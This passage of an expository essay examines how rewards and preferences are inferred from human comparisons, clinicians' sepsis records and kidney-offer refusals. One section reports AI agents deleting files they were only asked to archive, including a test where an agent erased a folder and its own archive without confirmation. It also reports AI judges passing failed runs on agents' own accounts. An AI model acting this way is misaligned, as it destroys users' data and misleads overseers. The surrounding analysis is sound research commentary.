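Knox and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, told them the payoffs were in dollars and let them practise driving. Each player then saw 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could choose one, call them the same or answer "can't tell". After dropping the "can't tell" answers and players who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because they had set the payoffs, they could calculate exactly what each model of comparison predicted.

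### Two ways to score a clip

The summed-reward model, which Knox and colleagues call partial return, adds up the reward inside the clip. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. If V(s) is the most a player can still earn from position s, and chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)].

Both models turn the difference between two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, favouring the higher sum or the lower regret.

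Suppose the van is on white road at a junction seven moves from the destination. Each move has a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 50, so a position n moves away is worth 51 − n. In clip A the van drives three squares towards the destination. In clip B it drives three squares into a side street and stops next to the dead end, ten moves from the destination.

| | Clip A: towards the destination | Clip B: into the dead end |
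|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the start | 44 | 44 |
| Value of the end | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose clip A 50 per cent of the time for any β. The regret model predicts 99.8 per cent when β is 1, and 82 per cent if people are less consistent and β is 0.25.

Knox and colleagues also give an example with two clips of a car. In one, the car is still speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, and in the other it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape incurs a penalty and the approach has not yet incurred one, so the first clip scores higher under the summed-reward model, even though the car is about to crash.

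### What the players chose

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its average loss on comparisons held back from fitting. The loss is lower when the model gives people's answers a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model predicts better, but it leaves much unexplained. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model loses 0.69 whenever a player calls two clips the same. The researchers had also designed the map to make the best route hard for players to see from most squares.

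A more direct test held the difference in summed reward fixed. Whether that difference was 1 or 2, players still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, which is good evidence that people considered what could happen after the clip.

Both models led to nearly optimal driving when trained on about 180 comparisons or more, but with between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The data included a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

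These results show that people care about prospects, but they don't establish that people care about having several options. In a game without chance, V depends only on the best route, so a spare route adds nothing to it. Suppose two clips have the same start and reward, and both end four moves from the destination. From the end of the first clip, a spare route would take six moves, while from the end of the second, the only alternative would take 14. The main road may be closed, and this will become clear before the van moves again.

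| Chance that the main road is closed | Value of the end with the 6-move spare | Value of the end with the 14-move alternative | Regret model's probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 20 per cent | 46.6 | 45.0 | 83% |

A player with a purely instrumental taste for options should prefer the six-move spare only when the road might close. A player who prefers it even when the road is certain to be open might value options for their own sake, or might be worried about taking a wrong turn. The players in Knox and colleagues' study compared clips only from a game without chance, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

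### Prospects recorded as reward

As Gleave and Toyer suggested, comparisons can still reveal preferences about states that experts avoid, such as heading for a wall at full speed. An engineer can also choose which pairs to show, and Bıyık developed methods for picking the pairs expected to be most informative.

An engineer who uses the summed-reward model will misread some of this information. The model can explain a preference for clip A only by giving more reward to the squares or moves in A than to those in B. The engineer will then conclude that people like having the van on the main road, when they only want it to reach the destination.

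*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Suppose people compare single moves from the same starting state and judge each by its reward plus the prospects it leads to. If the comparisons connect all the states, a summed-reward model that assigns reward to states will learn a reward for each state equal to that state's value plus a constant. If people compare longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

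They show how badly this can turn out in an example with three states. A machine waits in an ordinary state worth 0, and when it tries to leave, it has a small probability at each step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone has a reward of −1 per step and leads to a goal, after which the machine returns to the ordinary state. If the probability is 1 in 15 and the goal is worth 20, repeating the cycle earns an average of 1.12 per step. The learned rewards, measured from the ordinary state, are 16.8 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal. People valued the stepping stone instrumentally, but the machine learned to value it for its own sake. Under the learned rewards, the cycle earns only 2.1 per step, because the machine spends most of its time waiting, while staying on the stepping stone earns 16.8. The machine therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step,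 the worst result possible.

The theorem about this outcome covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever a machine can reach the real goal only occasionally but can stay in a promising position indefinitely.

### When the mistake is harmless

In a 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion for models that score actions instead of states. An action's advantage is Q − V, its shortfall from the best action available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the delivery example, each move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and each move into the dead end has one of −2. If people choose by regret and an engineer fits the summed-reward model, the scores the model learns approximate these advantages.

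If the scores are exact, a machine that treats them as rewards behaves as it would under the true reward, whatever discount factor the engineer uses. This is because no route can total more than 0, and a route totals 0 only if every action in it is the best one available. Exact advantages are the true reward plus a potential-based shaping bonus in which each state's potential is its value. Marklund and colleagues' machine collected the value of its state again at every step, whereas an advantage subtracts the value of the state the machine is leaving. With exact advantages, staying on the stepping stone would score −2.1 per step, so the machine would move on.

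The learned scores are only approximate, however, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every score. In the delivery game, driving into a house leaves the van where it is and has an advantage of −1. If the learned scores are all 2 too high, the van gains 1 each time it does this, so it can increase its total indefinitely by never finishing. If they are all 20 too low, a van seven moves from the destination scores −140 by completing the delivery but −114 by hitting a sheep on the next square, which also ends the task. Ending a task is irreversible, so an arbitrary constant can determine whether the machine avoids an irreversible step or rushes towards it.

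Knox and colleagues compared machines that treated the learned scores as rewards with machines that took the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice the constant doesn't affect. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, and in 73 of those, the one that did better was the one expected from the suspected bias about ending the task. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task brought the best action's score closer to 0 in each state but did not completely remove the bias.

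Like other stored shaping bonuses, even exact advantages may not transfer to a new map. If the council opened the far end of the side street and made it a shortcut, the van would still lose 2 under the old scores for each move into it.

The same reasoning may help explain how companies train language models from comparisons. Annotators usually compare single responses, and engineers then train the model to produce a highly rated next response without counting later turns. This is correct if the rating is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, but seems short-sighted if the rating is a reward. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* presents the advantage interpretation as a hypothesis about what annotators do.

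### Beliefs and the wording of the question

The regret model assumes that people know how the world works. A player who wrongly thinks the side street is open at the far end may prefer clip B. An analyst who fits the regret model with the correct map would conclude that this player wants the van in the street. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring a clip by its summed reward plus what the person believes the final position is worth. The analyst estimates those beliefs along with the reward, and the beliefs don't need to be correct.

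Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people with the same goal. One of them wrongly believed that a robot could pass through the outer walls of a five-by-five grid and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because beliefs about what would happen next cancelled out.

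Pairs of clips with the same ending could also help identify an intrinsic taste for options. Suppose two clips have the same start, end and cost, but one route passes several side roads and the other follows a walled lane. In a game without chance, a player who prefers the route with side roads can't be hoping to use them later. If a road might have closed along the way, the player could instead prefer that route because the lane seemed too risky, even though nothing went wrong.

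People's answers also depend on what researchers ask. In a later study of the delivery game, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with the answers of people asked which path they preferred, the first group's were significantly closer to summed reward, but the second group's were not significantly closer to regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

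Teaching people to calculate either score had a stronger effect in the same game. When players moved to an unfamiliar spaceship game, training in summed reward still influenced their answers, but training in regret did not. Even so, regret fitted untrained players' answers better than summed reward fitted the answers of players trained in it. People seem to consider prospects without being told to, but an engineer who asks about immediate outcomes will collect less evidence that they do.

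Other researchers have changed the method instead of the question. *SP3O* (2026) includes an estimate of future reward in its model of how people compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories, so the score leaves out fewer prospects.

### Judges of software agents

When chance plays a part, regret depends on the quality of each decision and not on luck. This matters for AI agents that use computers, because an agent that erases a folder without checking its contents has made a bad decision even if, by luck, it loses nothing important.

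Such mistakes happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, including some in which agents deleted files they had been asked to archive or rename. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried them out without asking for confirmation, and also deleted the archive it had just made. A judge that checked only whether the agent had followed its instructions would presumably pass this run.

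Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because people can't review every run. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these judges on 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each recording as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 especially hard recordings, the best judge was right less than 70 per cent of the time and the average judge 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested.

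Dylan, Quinn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that this kind of error matters more than a judge's overall agreement with the truth. Leniency could be especially harmful when an agent deletes something. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screen, so a judge could easily miss a deletion that the agent didn't mention.

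Sun and colleagues' annotators rated successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the user's intent, and sorted the causes of failure into errors of planning, action, perception and memory. These labels do not single out irreversible steps. A needless deletion might lower the rating for intent, but many harmless detours might lower it too.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) comes closer with a benchmark in which judges choose between whole runs. The judges often failed to mark down a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had gone well. A judge that added up a score for each turn would make this mistake, since ten good turns worth 1 each outweigh a final loss of 5. The benchmark doesn't establish that judges reason this way, and a safety violation need not be irreversible. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), the researchers told the judge which kind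 of risky action to look for and asked whether the agent had taken it. This tests whether a judge recognises a named risk, but not whether it would object to a deletion unprompted.

There is therefore little evidence on whether judges mark down steps for being irreversible. A direct test could compare two runs that both finish the task and leave the same useful files. In one, the agent would move old files to a recycle bin, and in the other it would erase them. A judge that looked only at whether the agent finished the task would rate the runs equally, much as the summed-reward model does with the two delivery clips. The test should also include users who want permanent erasure, for example before selling a laptop, because a judge that penalised every deletion would get those cases wrong.

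## Sepsis treatment: unsafe doses and unrecoverable states

Researchers can build two software runs that differ only in whether a deletion is permanent, but they can't run such a test on patients. They have to use records of past care, in which some patients reached a state where nobody could save them. Much of this work concerns sepsis, the body's damaging response to an infection. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) cites a figure of 258,000 American deaths from sepsis a year.

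Antibiotics attack the infection, while intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) keep blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. Fluid can collect in the lungs, and a sudden change in vasopressor dose can make blood pressure swing dangerously. Clinicians typically set a target for average blood pressure, such as 65 mmHg, and adjust the vasopressor to reach it. They may choose a low dose partly to keep the option of raising it if the patient gets worse, or simply because the patient needs no more.

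Most of the records come from MIMIC, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One version, MIMIC-IV, covers more than 60,000 intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. Researchers usually take up to 72 hours of each stay, divide it into four-hour steps and describe each step with 40 to 50 measurements. Many sort the fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. If a patient's blood pressure fell and a nurse raised the dose within the same four hours, the data may not show which came first.

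### What clinicians seem to aim for

Lee and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the vasopressor doses given to 17,898 patients. The reward they inferred was low for withholding the drug when a patient had low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets, and high for giving a large dose. Clinical experts found this sensible. A policy trained on the reward chose the same dose level as the clinicians 79 per cent of the time.

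However, the search for a reward started from a network that imitated the clinicians and already matched their choices 80 per cent of the time, so the reward added nothing to prediction. It may not explain the choices either, because it depends on actions as well as states. As with Zurcher's engines, such a reward can just restate a habit. For example, clinicians give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, so the reward for doing so is high.

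Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, used a reward that depends only on the patient's state. They sorted the measurements of 6,224 sepsis patients and 4,488 patients with low blood pressure into 200 typical states for each condition, then inferred the reward with maximum-entropy IRL. They scored each stay by how far, on average, the clinicians' actions fell short of the best actions under that reward, removed the worst half, and ran IRL again on the rest.

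The results for low blood pressure look plausible. Lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, averaged 1.98 mmol/L in the 25 states with the highest reward after pruning and 5.30 in the 25 with the lowest. The sepsis results are harder to accept. Patients in the 25 highest-reward states after pruning were breathing pure oxygen, while those in the lowest-reward states averaged 94 per cent oxygen. Ordinary air is 21 per cent oxygen, and no clinician aims to keep a patient on 100. The reward may instead reflect where very ill patients spent their time, or how the researchers filled in missing readings.

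The stays that Bovenzi and colleagues removed were not significantly more likely than the others to end in death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). They point out that death is a crude measure of care, but the result does not support the idea that departing from the consensus is a mistake. Pruning may also discard the stays in which a taste for keeping options open is easiest to see, because a clinician who is more careful than their colleagues departs from the consensus too.

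### A match of 99.6 per cent

Waiting to take a patient off a ventilator has option value. The team can learn more by leaving the breathing tube in for a few more hours, but if they take it out too early, they may have to put it back. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reviews a 2019 study in which Yu, Liu and Zhao used IRL to infer how clinicians weigh such considerations. The reward had seven weights, covering unstable vital signs, time on the ventilator, and successful and failed removals of the tube.

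A policy trained on the inferred weights agreed with the clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6 per cent of the time, and a baseline policy that gave all seven weights the same value agreed 99.7 per cent. For sedative doses, which had four levels, the figures were 54.2 and 53.5 per cent. Yet the inferred weights were far from equal.

The gap of 0.1 percentage points is one decision in a thousand, and it favours the baseline. We can't tell from it which weights are closer to what clinicians want. As Riachi and colleagues note, ventilation has only two settings and the decisions that matter are rare, so overall agreement is not very informative. If each patient's record contained 250 decisions and one removal of the tube, a model that removed every tube one step too late would still agree with the clinicians 99.6 per cent of the time.

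The study narrows down the possible weights a little, because three policies with randomly chosen weights agreed with the clinicians much less often. But Riachi and colleagues suspect that many other sets of weights would do well, because the terms move together. A failed removal disturbs the vital signs and adds hours on the ventilator, so a clinician who dislikes any one of these will try to avoid all of them. To learn more, researchers would need to report how many removals each policy predicted correctly and how many it missed. They would also need patients for whom the considerations conflict.

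### Making unsafe treatments to learn from

Inverse constraint learning needs examples of behaviour that experts avoid, but researchers cannot treat patients badly to collect them. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) use a model to generate these examples. Their method, the Constraint Transformer, takes a patient's history into account using the type of neural network behind language models.

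The researchers first train a model on records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, to predict each dose, the patient's next state and the reward. The reward is based on SOFA, a score for organ failure, and falls when the score is above 6 or rising. The model also takes the total reward still to come as an input. The researchers give it a real patient's starting state and set this total unusually high, and the model generates a ten-step sequence, often with more aggressive treatment. They label these sequences as violations because they reason that a treatment expected to earn more reward than clinicians obtained probably breaks a rule that clinicians follow.

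A second network gives each treatment sequence a cost,

C = Σₜ wₜ · cₜ,

where cₜ is the cost of step t in view of the history up to then, and wₜ is how much that step counts. Training raises the average of log C for the generated sequences and lowers it for the real ones. The researchers then train a treatment policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost below a limit.

The labels are the weak point because nobody received the generated treatments, so we don't know whether they would have been harmful. The network may also learn to tell artificial records from real ones instead of unsafe treatment from safe treatment. As a check, Fang and colleagues show that patients with higher costs died more often, and attribute this to poor decisions. But costs also rose with organ failure and lactate, and sicker patients die more often even when treated well.

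A policy trained with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, motivated the constraint because it often recommended very high vasopressor doses and abrupt changes. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and Fang and colleagues cite research linking doses above 0.75 to higher mortality.

| Vasopressor recommendation | Physicians | DDPG, no constraint | With the learned constraint |
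|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% | 0% |

The zeros are less of a success than they appear, because the constrained policy never recommended a dose above 0.11. It would therefore withhold high doses from every patient, including those whose physicians thought them necessary. A constraint that matched the physicians' own would have allowed such doses in about 2 per cent of cases. Fang and colleagues consider the policy reasonable because a version with handwritten limits was even stricter and gave almost no vasopressor.

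Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For consecutive doses to differ by more than 0.75, one of them must be above 0.75, and each dose is part of at most two changes. In records of ten steps, if 7.44 per cent of doses are that high, at most about 16.5 per cent of changes can be that large, not 21 per cent. Fang and colleagues also report that the constrained policy's vasopressor doses differed from the physicians' by 1.13 on a measure of typical error, compared with 0.32 for a policy that gives no drugs. A policy whose doses never exceed 0.11 can't be that much further from the physicians' doses than one that gives nothing. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different policy, scale or group of patients.

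### A score based on who survived

Fang and colleagues could not try their policy on patients, so they scored it against the records. They took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, and calculated how far the policy's dose was from the physician's for each. They selected the half with the smallest differences, and the score was the percentage of that half who had survived. If the size of the difference were unrelated to survival, the score would be about 50 per cent.

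| Policy | Score for vasopressors | Score for both treatments |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.45 | 51.15 |
| CDT, no constraint | 62.45 | 58.90 |
| CDT, handwritten limits | 59.85 | 57.80 |
| CDT, limits written by GPT-4 | 60.15 | 56.35 |
| CDT, learned constraint | 65.20 | 60.00 |

CDT, another learning algorithm, uses the patient's history and accounts for 7.75 of the 8.85 points by which the constrained policy beat DDPG on both treatments. The learned constraint adds only 1.1. The limits written by GPT-4 scored higher than the learned constraint with one of the three other algorithms that Fang and colleagues tried.

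More seriously, a policy can score well only by agreeing with physicians whose patients survived. If it recommended a better treatment than any physician had tried, the difference in dose would count against it for survivors. Survivors were also probably less ill and needed less vasopressor, so a policy that recommends very little will resemble their treatment without having saved anyone. If 80 of 100 survivors received no vasopressor, compared with 40 of 100 patients who died, a policy that never gives the drug would exactly match the treatment of 120 patients. Two-thirds of them lived, so it would score about 67 per cent. In the table, the policy with handwritten limits gave practically no vasopressor and still scored 59.85. A perfect copy of the physicians would tie for every patient and score about 50.

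Standard statistical estimates give conflicting results for the constrained policy. It ranked first of ten under weighted importance sampling, which relies most on patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's, but last under the doubly robust estimate, which combines that approach with a model of how good each action is.

### When no treatment can help

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses patients' outcomes instead of assuming that clinicians chose well. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. This is the clinical counterpart of the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a car can no longer avoid the wall.

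They train two networks with no discounting. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. If the networks learn perfectly, then for treatment a in state s,

−Q_D(s, a) = the lowest achievable probability of death

Q_R(s, a) = the highest achievable probability of recovery.

Both estimates are for a patient who gets the best possible treatment after a. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. Every stay ends in one of the two outcomes, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and the second network is used to catch errors in the first. Fatemi and colleagues also derive a rule for avoiding dangerous treatments: choose a with probability no higher than 1 + Q_D(s, a). If a treatment leads to a dead-end 80 per cent of the time, the rule lets a policy choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

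This gives recoverability a purely instrumental value, since the reward contains no bonus for having treatments available.

Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and kept a fifth for testing. A red flag meant an estimated risk of death above about 25 per cent, and a yellow flag meant one above about 15 per cent. In the first eight hours of care, 89.3 per cent of the patients who later died had no flag. By 48 hours before death, 2.7 per cent of these patients had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent among survivors. At 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12 per cent of treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent.

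Long-lasting flags were more informative. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6 per cent of patients who died and 0.5 per cent of survivors. In a test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, those rates come to about 92 and 13 people, so roughly seven in eight patients with such a flag died. A first flag is a much weaker sign that a patient will die. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, and 77 of them survived.

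A 25 per cent risk is also far from certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends. To limit the effect of estimation errors, they judged each state by the median of the 25 treatments, not the best. Suppose one patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovery with a single treatment and 20 per cent with the other 24, while another has a 90 per cent chance with all of them. The two states are equally good under the definition of a dead-end, but only the first would be flagged under the median. The flags therefore partly measure how many good options remain, although the researchers chose the median for a different reason.

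### Outcomes and choices

The Constraint Transformer learns from clinicians' choices, while the dead-end networks learn from patients' outcomes. Choices can show which doses clinicians avoid, but clinicians may avoid a dose because it is dangerous, because protocol forbids it or because they want to keep something in reserve. Outcomes can show which patients recovered after which treatments, even if clinicians often chose badly, but not how much a clinician would give up to keep a patient recoverable.

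An analyst could combine the two by giving the dead-end estimate a weight in IRL, as with the reversibility estimate for robots, provided that the estimate came from another hospital's records. The weight alone would not establish an intrinsic taste for keeping options open, because anyone who wants patients to live will avoid dead ends. The analyst would also need cases like the two patients above, who have the same best chance of recovery but different numbers of good treatments. Even then, a clinician might prefer the state with more good treatments only because a single good treatment might be unavailable or hard to identify.

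Outcomes also depend on clinicians' choices. Fatemi and colleagues count a death from the last entry in the record, which may come after the team has disconnected life support or the patient has asked to stop treatment. One of their examples includes notes about moving the patient to "comfort measures only". If clinicians withdraw treatment whenever they believe a state is hopeless, nearly everyone in that state will die, and the clinicians will seem to have been right. Some of those patients might have lived with further treatment, but we can't tell from the data because nobody tried it.

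### Preferences from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) look for clinicians' judgements in the discharge summaries they write. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays from 1 (a sudden death that care might have prevented) to 5 (a good recovery). The researchers turned the scores into pairwise preferences and fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving more weight to summaries that described sepsis care in detail. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

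The reward correlated more strongly than one based only on death with the number of days in the first week that patients spent alive and without organ support (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with death itself (−0.57 compared with −0.64). Patients whose treatment was closer to the resulting policy also tended to come off vasopressors sooner. The pattern held, with smaller effects, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

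Tan and colleagues suggest that the summaries capture reversibility among other aspects of care. But they prompted the language model to weigh the "reversibility of organ failure", so its presence in the scores is not evidence that clinicians had expressed it as a preference. The scale also ranks an abrupt death with "potentially salvageable components" below an inevitable death, which reflects the researchers' own judgement about lost chances. Organ recovery is also different from a clinician's ability to reverse a treatment.

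The summaries are also made in hindsight, so the score gives no credit to a clinician who held something in reserve that the patient never needed. The method then adds up rewards over at most 72 hours to explain a score for the whole hospital stay. As in the delivery game, it can do this only by counting the patient's prospects as reward.

Part of the evaluation has the same weakness as Fang and colleagues' score. Tan and colleagues found that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's recommendations received more fluid and vasopressor, and concluded that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But if a policy usually recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differs most from it will necessarily be those who received high doses. The researchers adjusted for several measures of illness at the start, and acknowledge that other differences between patients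 may remain.

### Reasons missing from the record

Clinicians can see a patient's skin and breathing, talk to the family and know what a colleague tried an hour ago. Much of this is never recorded in the database. An unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder, and it can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look worse at the bedside. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40 to 30 per cent for those who look worse, and from 10 to 5 per cent for the others. Clinicians give it to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second.

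| | Looked worse | Looked better | Died overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 24 of 80 died | 1 of 20 died | 25% |
| Did not receive it | 8 of 20 died | 8 of 80 died | 16% |

The drug helps everyone, but those who received it died more often. With a method that learns from outcomes, like the dead-end networks, the drug would therefore appear to make patients harder to save. IRL applied to the records alone would instead make clinicians appear indifferent to the drug, because they gave it to exactly half of these patients. In fact, their decisions depended strongly on what they saw.

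Several results in the sepsis studies could have this explanation. Fatemi and colleagues find that doses of fluid and vasopressor rose steeply four to eight hours before the first flag, and suggest that treatment choices may have helped push patients into dead-ends. Clinicians could equally have raised the doses because they saw the patient getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores and estimated values before the flag, but this similarity rules out only differences recorded in the database.

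Fang and colleagues show that patients in the same recorded state received different vasopressor doses, and take this as evidence that physicians use the patient's history. A network given the whole record can account for that history, but not for unrecorded information. Bovenzi and colleagues' pruning would remove a clinician who departed from the consensus for a good but unrecorded reason. Discharge summaries may contain some of these reasons, but Tan and colleagues use the summaries only to score the stay, and their reward and policy take only the structured measurements as input.

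The problem is worse when the data lack examples of some treatment choices. Riachi and colleagues describe a policy that recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. Severe cases in the data had poor outcomes despite aggressive treatment, and the data included no untreated severe cases to show that doing less would have been worse.

More records of the same kind would not remove these errors. Researchers could look for differences in treatment that have nothing to do with the patient, such as those caused by a drug shortage or a change in hospital protocol. Comparing clinicians might also reveal different attitudes to risk, as Riachi and colleagues suggest, but only if hospitals assign patients to clinicians at random, and they often give the hardest cases to particular clinicians. To learn about reserves, researchers could ask clinicians who are setting a dose why they did not go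 higher and what they would do if the patient's blood pressure fell again. The answers would have to be recorded before anyone knew whether the patient would live.

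## Kidney offers: the value of waiting

Published rules largely determine the future options of patients waiting for a kidney, whereas an analyst studying sepsis has to guess what options a clinician expected to have the next day. When a deceased donor's kidneys become available in the United States, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and the kidneys go to the highest-ranked patients who accept. Each patient, usually with a surgeon's advice, has about an hour to make a final decision. Declining carries no penalty, but a patient who accepts leaves the list and can't exchange the kidney if a better one comes along.

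Patients often decline kidney offers. In 2018, fewer than a fifth of the almost 100,000 people on the waitlist received a transplant, yet about a fifth of the kidneys surgeons recovered went unused. In *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) treat refusals as evidence of option value and estimate how much patients expect to gain by waiting.

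### When to accept

Deciding when to take an irreversible step while offers arrive one at a time is an optimal stopping problem. Suppose a patient gets at most one offer a year, of a kidney that would add 10, 6 or 2 years of life compared with never getting one from the list. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the patient dies or becomes too ill for a transplant, and so gains nothing. If V is the value of declining, then

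V = 0.8 × E[max(next offer, V)].

The patient should accept any kidney worth more than V. If the chances of the three kidneys are 20, 30 and 50 per cent, we can guess that the patient will accept the best two and decline the third. Then V = 0.8 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × V), which gives V = 5.1. The guess is right because 6 is above 5.1 and 2 is below it.

| Patient | Chance of a 10 | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 2 | Threshold | Accepts |
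|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prospects | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.1 | 10 or 6 |
| Better kidneys likelier | 40% | 30% | 30% | 6.2 | 10 only |
| Incompatible with 85% of donors | 3% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 1.8 | Any |

The second patient declines a kidney that the first would accept, and the third accepts one that the other two would decline. All three want only to live longer and, as in the waiting example with two payoffs, they value keeping the choice open only as a means to that.

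### Working back from refusals

Agarwal and colleagues used records of 9,623 patients who were on the New York area's waiting list between 2010 and 2013. These patients received 2.7 million offers and accepted 0.14 per cent of them. The rate is so low partly because a kidney that patients keep declining is offered to thousands of them in turn. The total also includes offers of kidneys that patients had ruled out in advance, for example by setting a maximum donor age. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on automating kidney allocation, notes that such filters decline offers without a new clinical review. Patients among the first ten in line for a kidney accepted about a quarter of the offers that passed their filters.

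To turn refusals into values, let K be what a kidney is worth to a patient. Agarwal and colleagues add a random shock to K for anything the surgeon notices that the database leaves out, and assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution. Then

probability of refusing = Φ(V − K), so K = V − Φ⁻¹(probability of refusing),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If patients of a certain type refuse a certain kind of kidney 99 per cent of the time, it is worth 2.33 units less to them than waiting. If waiting is worth 3, the kidney is worth 0.67. If waiting is worth only 1, the same refusal rate implies that the kidney is worth −1.33, which is worse than never getting one from the list.

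The analyst can calculate V using the allocation rules and the records of past donors. For each donor, the records show how much priority a patient needed to get an offer. The rules give the priority that any patient would have after any further wait, so the analyst can work out which of those kidneys the patient would have been offered. The refusal rate for each offer then determines its expected gain, which is 0.40 units for a kidney that the patient would refuse half the time, but only 0.003 for one that they would refuse 99 per cent of the time. V is the sum of these gains over future years, discounted and adjusted for the chance that the patient has left the list.

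Unlike Rust's program, this method doesn't have to recalculate V for every trial set of values, which makes it practical to include about 80 variables describing patients and donors. It also adds a random shock to the transplant but not to waiting, so waiting is valuable only because of the kidneys that may come. Frick and colleagues' criticism of dynamic logit, which gives every action its own shock, therefore applies less here. But if some of the shocks are really surgeons' mistakes, the method counts future mistakes as benefits and overstates V.

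Choices reveal only differences in value, so the method needs a zero point. Agarwal and colleagues assign a value of zero to declining every offer. This option includes life on dialysis, the chance of a kidney from a living donor, and death. They prove that the choice of zero point doesn't affect their forecasts for new list rules, provided the rules don't change what happens to someone who declines everything. That assumption seems reasonable for dialysis but less certain for living donors, since a patient who expects a longer wait might search harder for one.

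The discount rate is also assumed, as it was for Zurcher. Agarwal and colleagues set it at 5 per cent a year and found similar results with 10 per cent, partly because the average patient leaves the list without receiving a kidney through it at a rate of about 16 per cent a year, which matters more than the discount rate.

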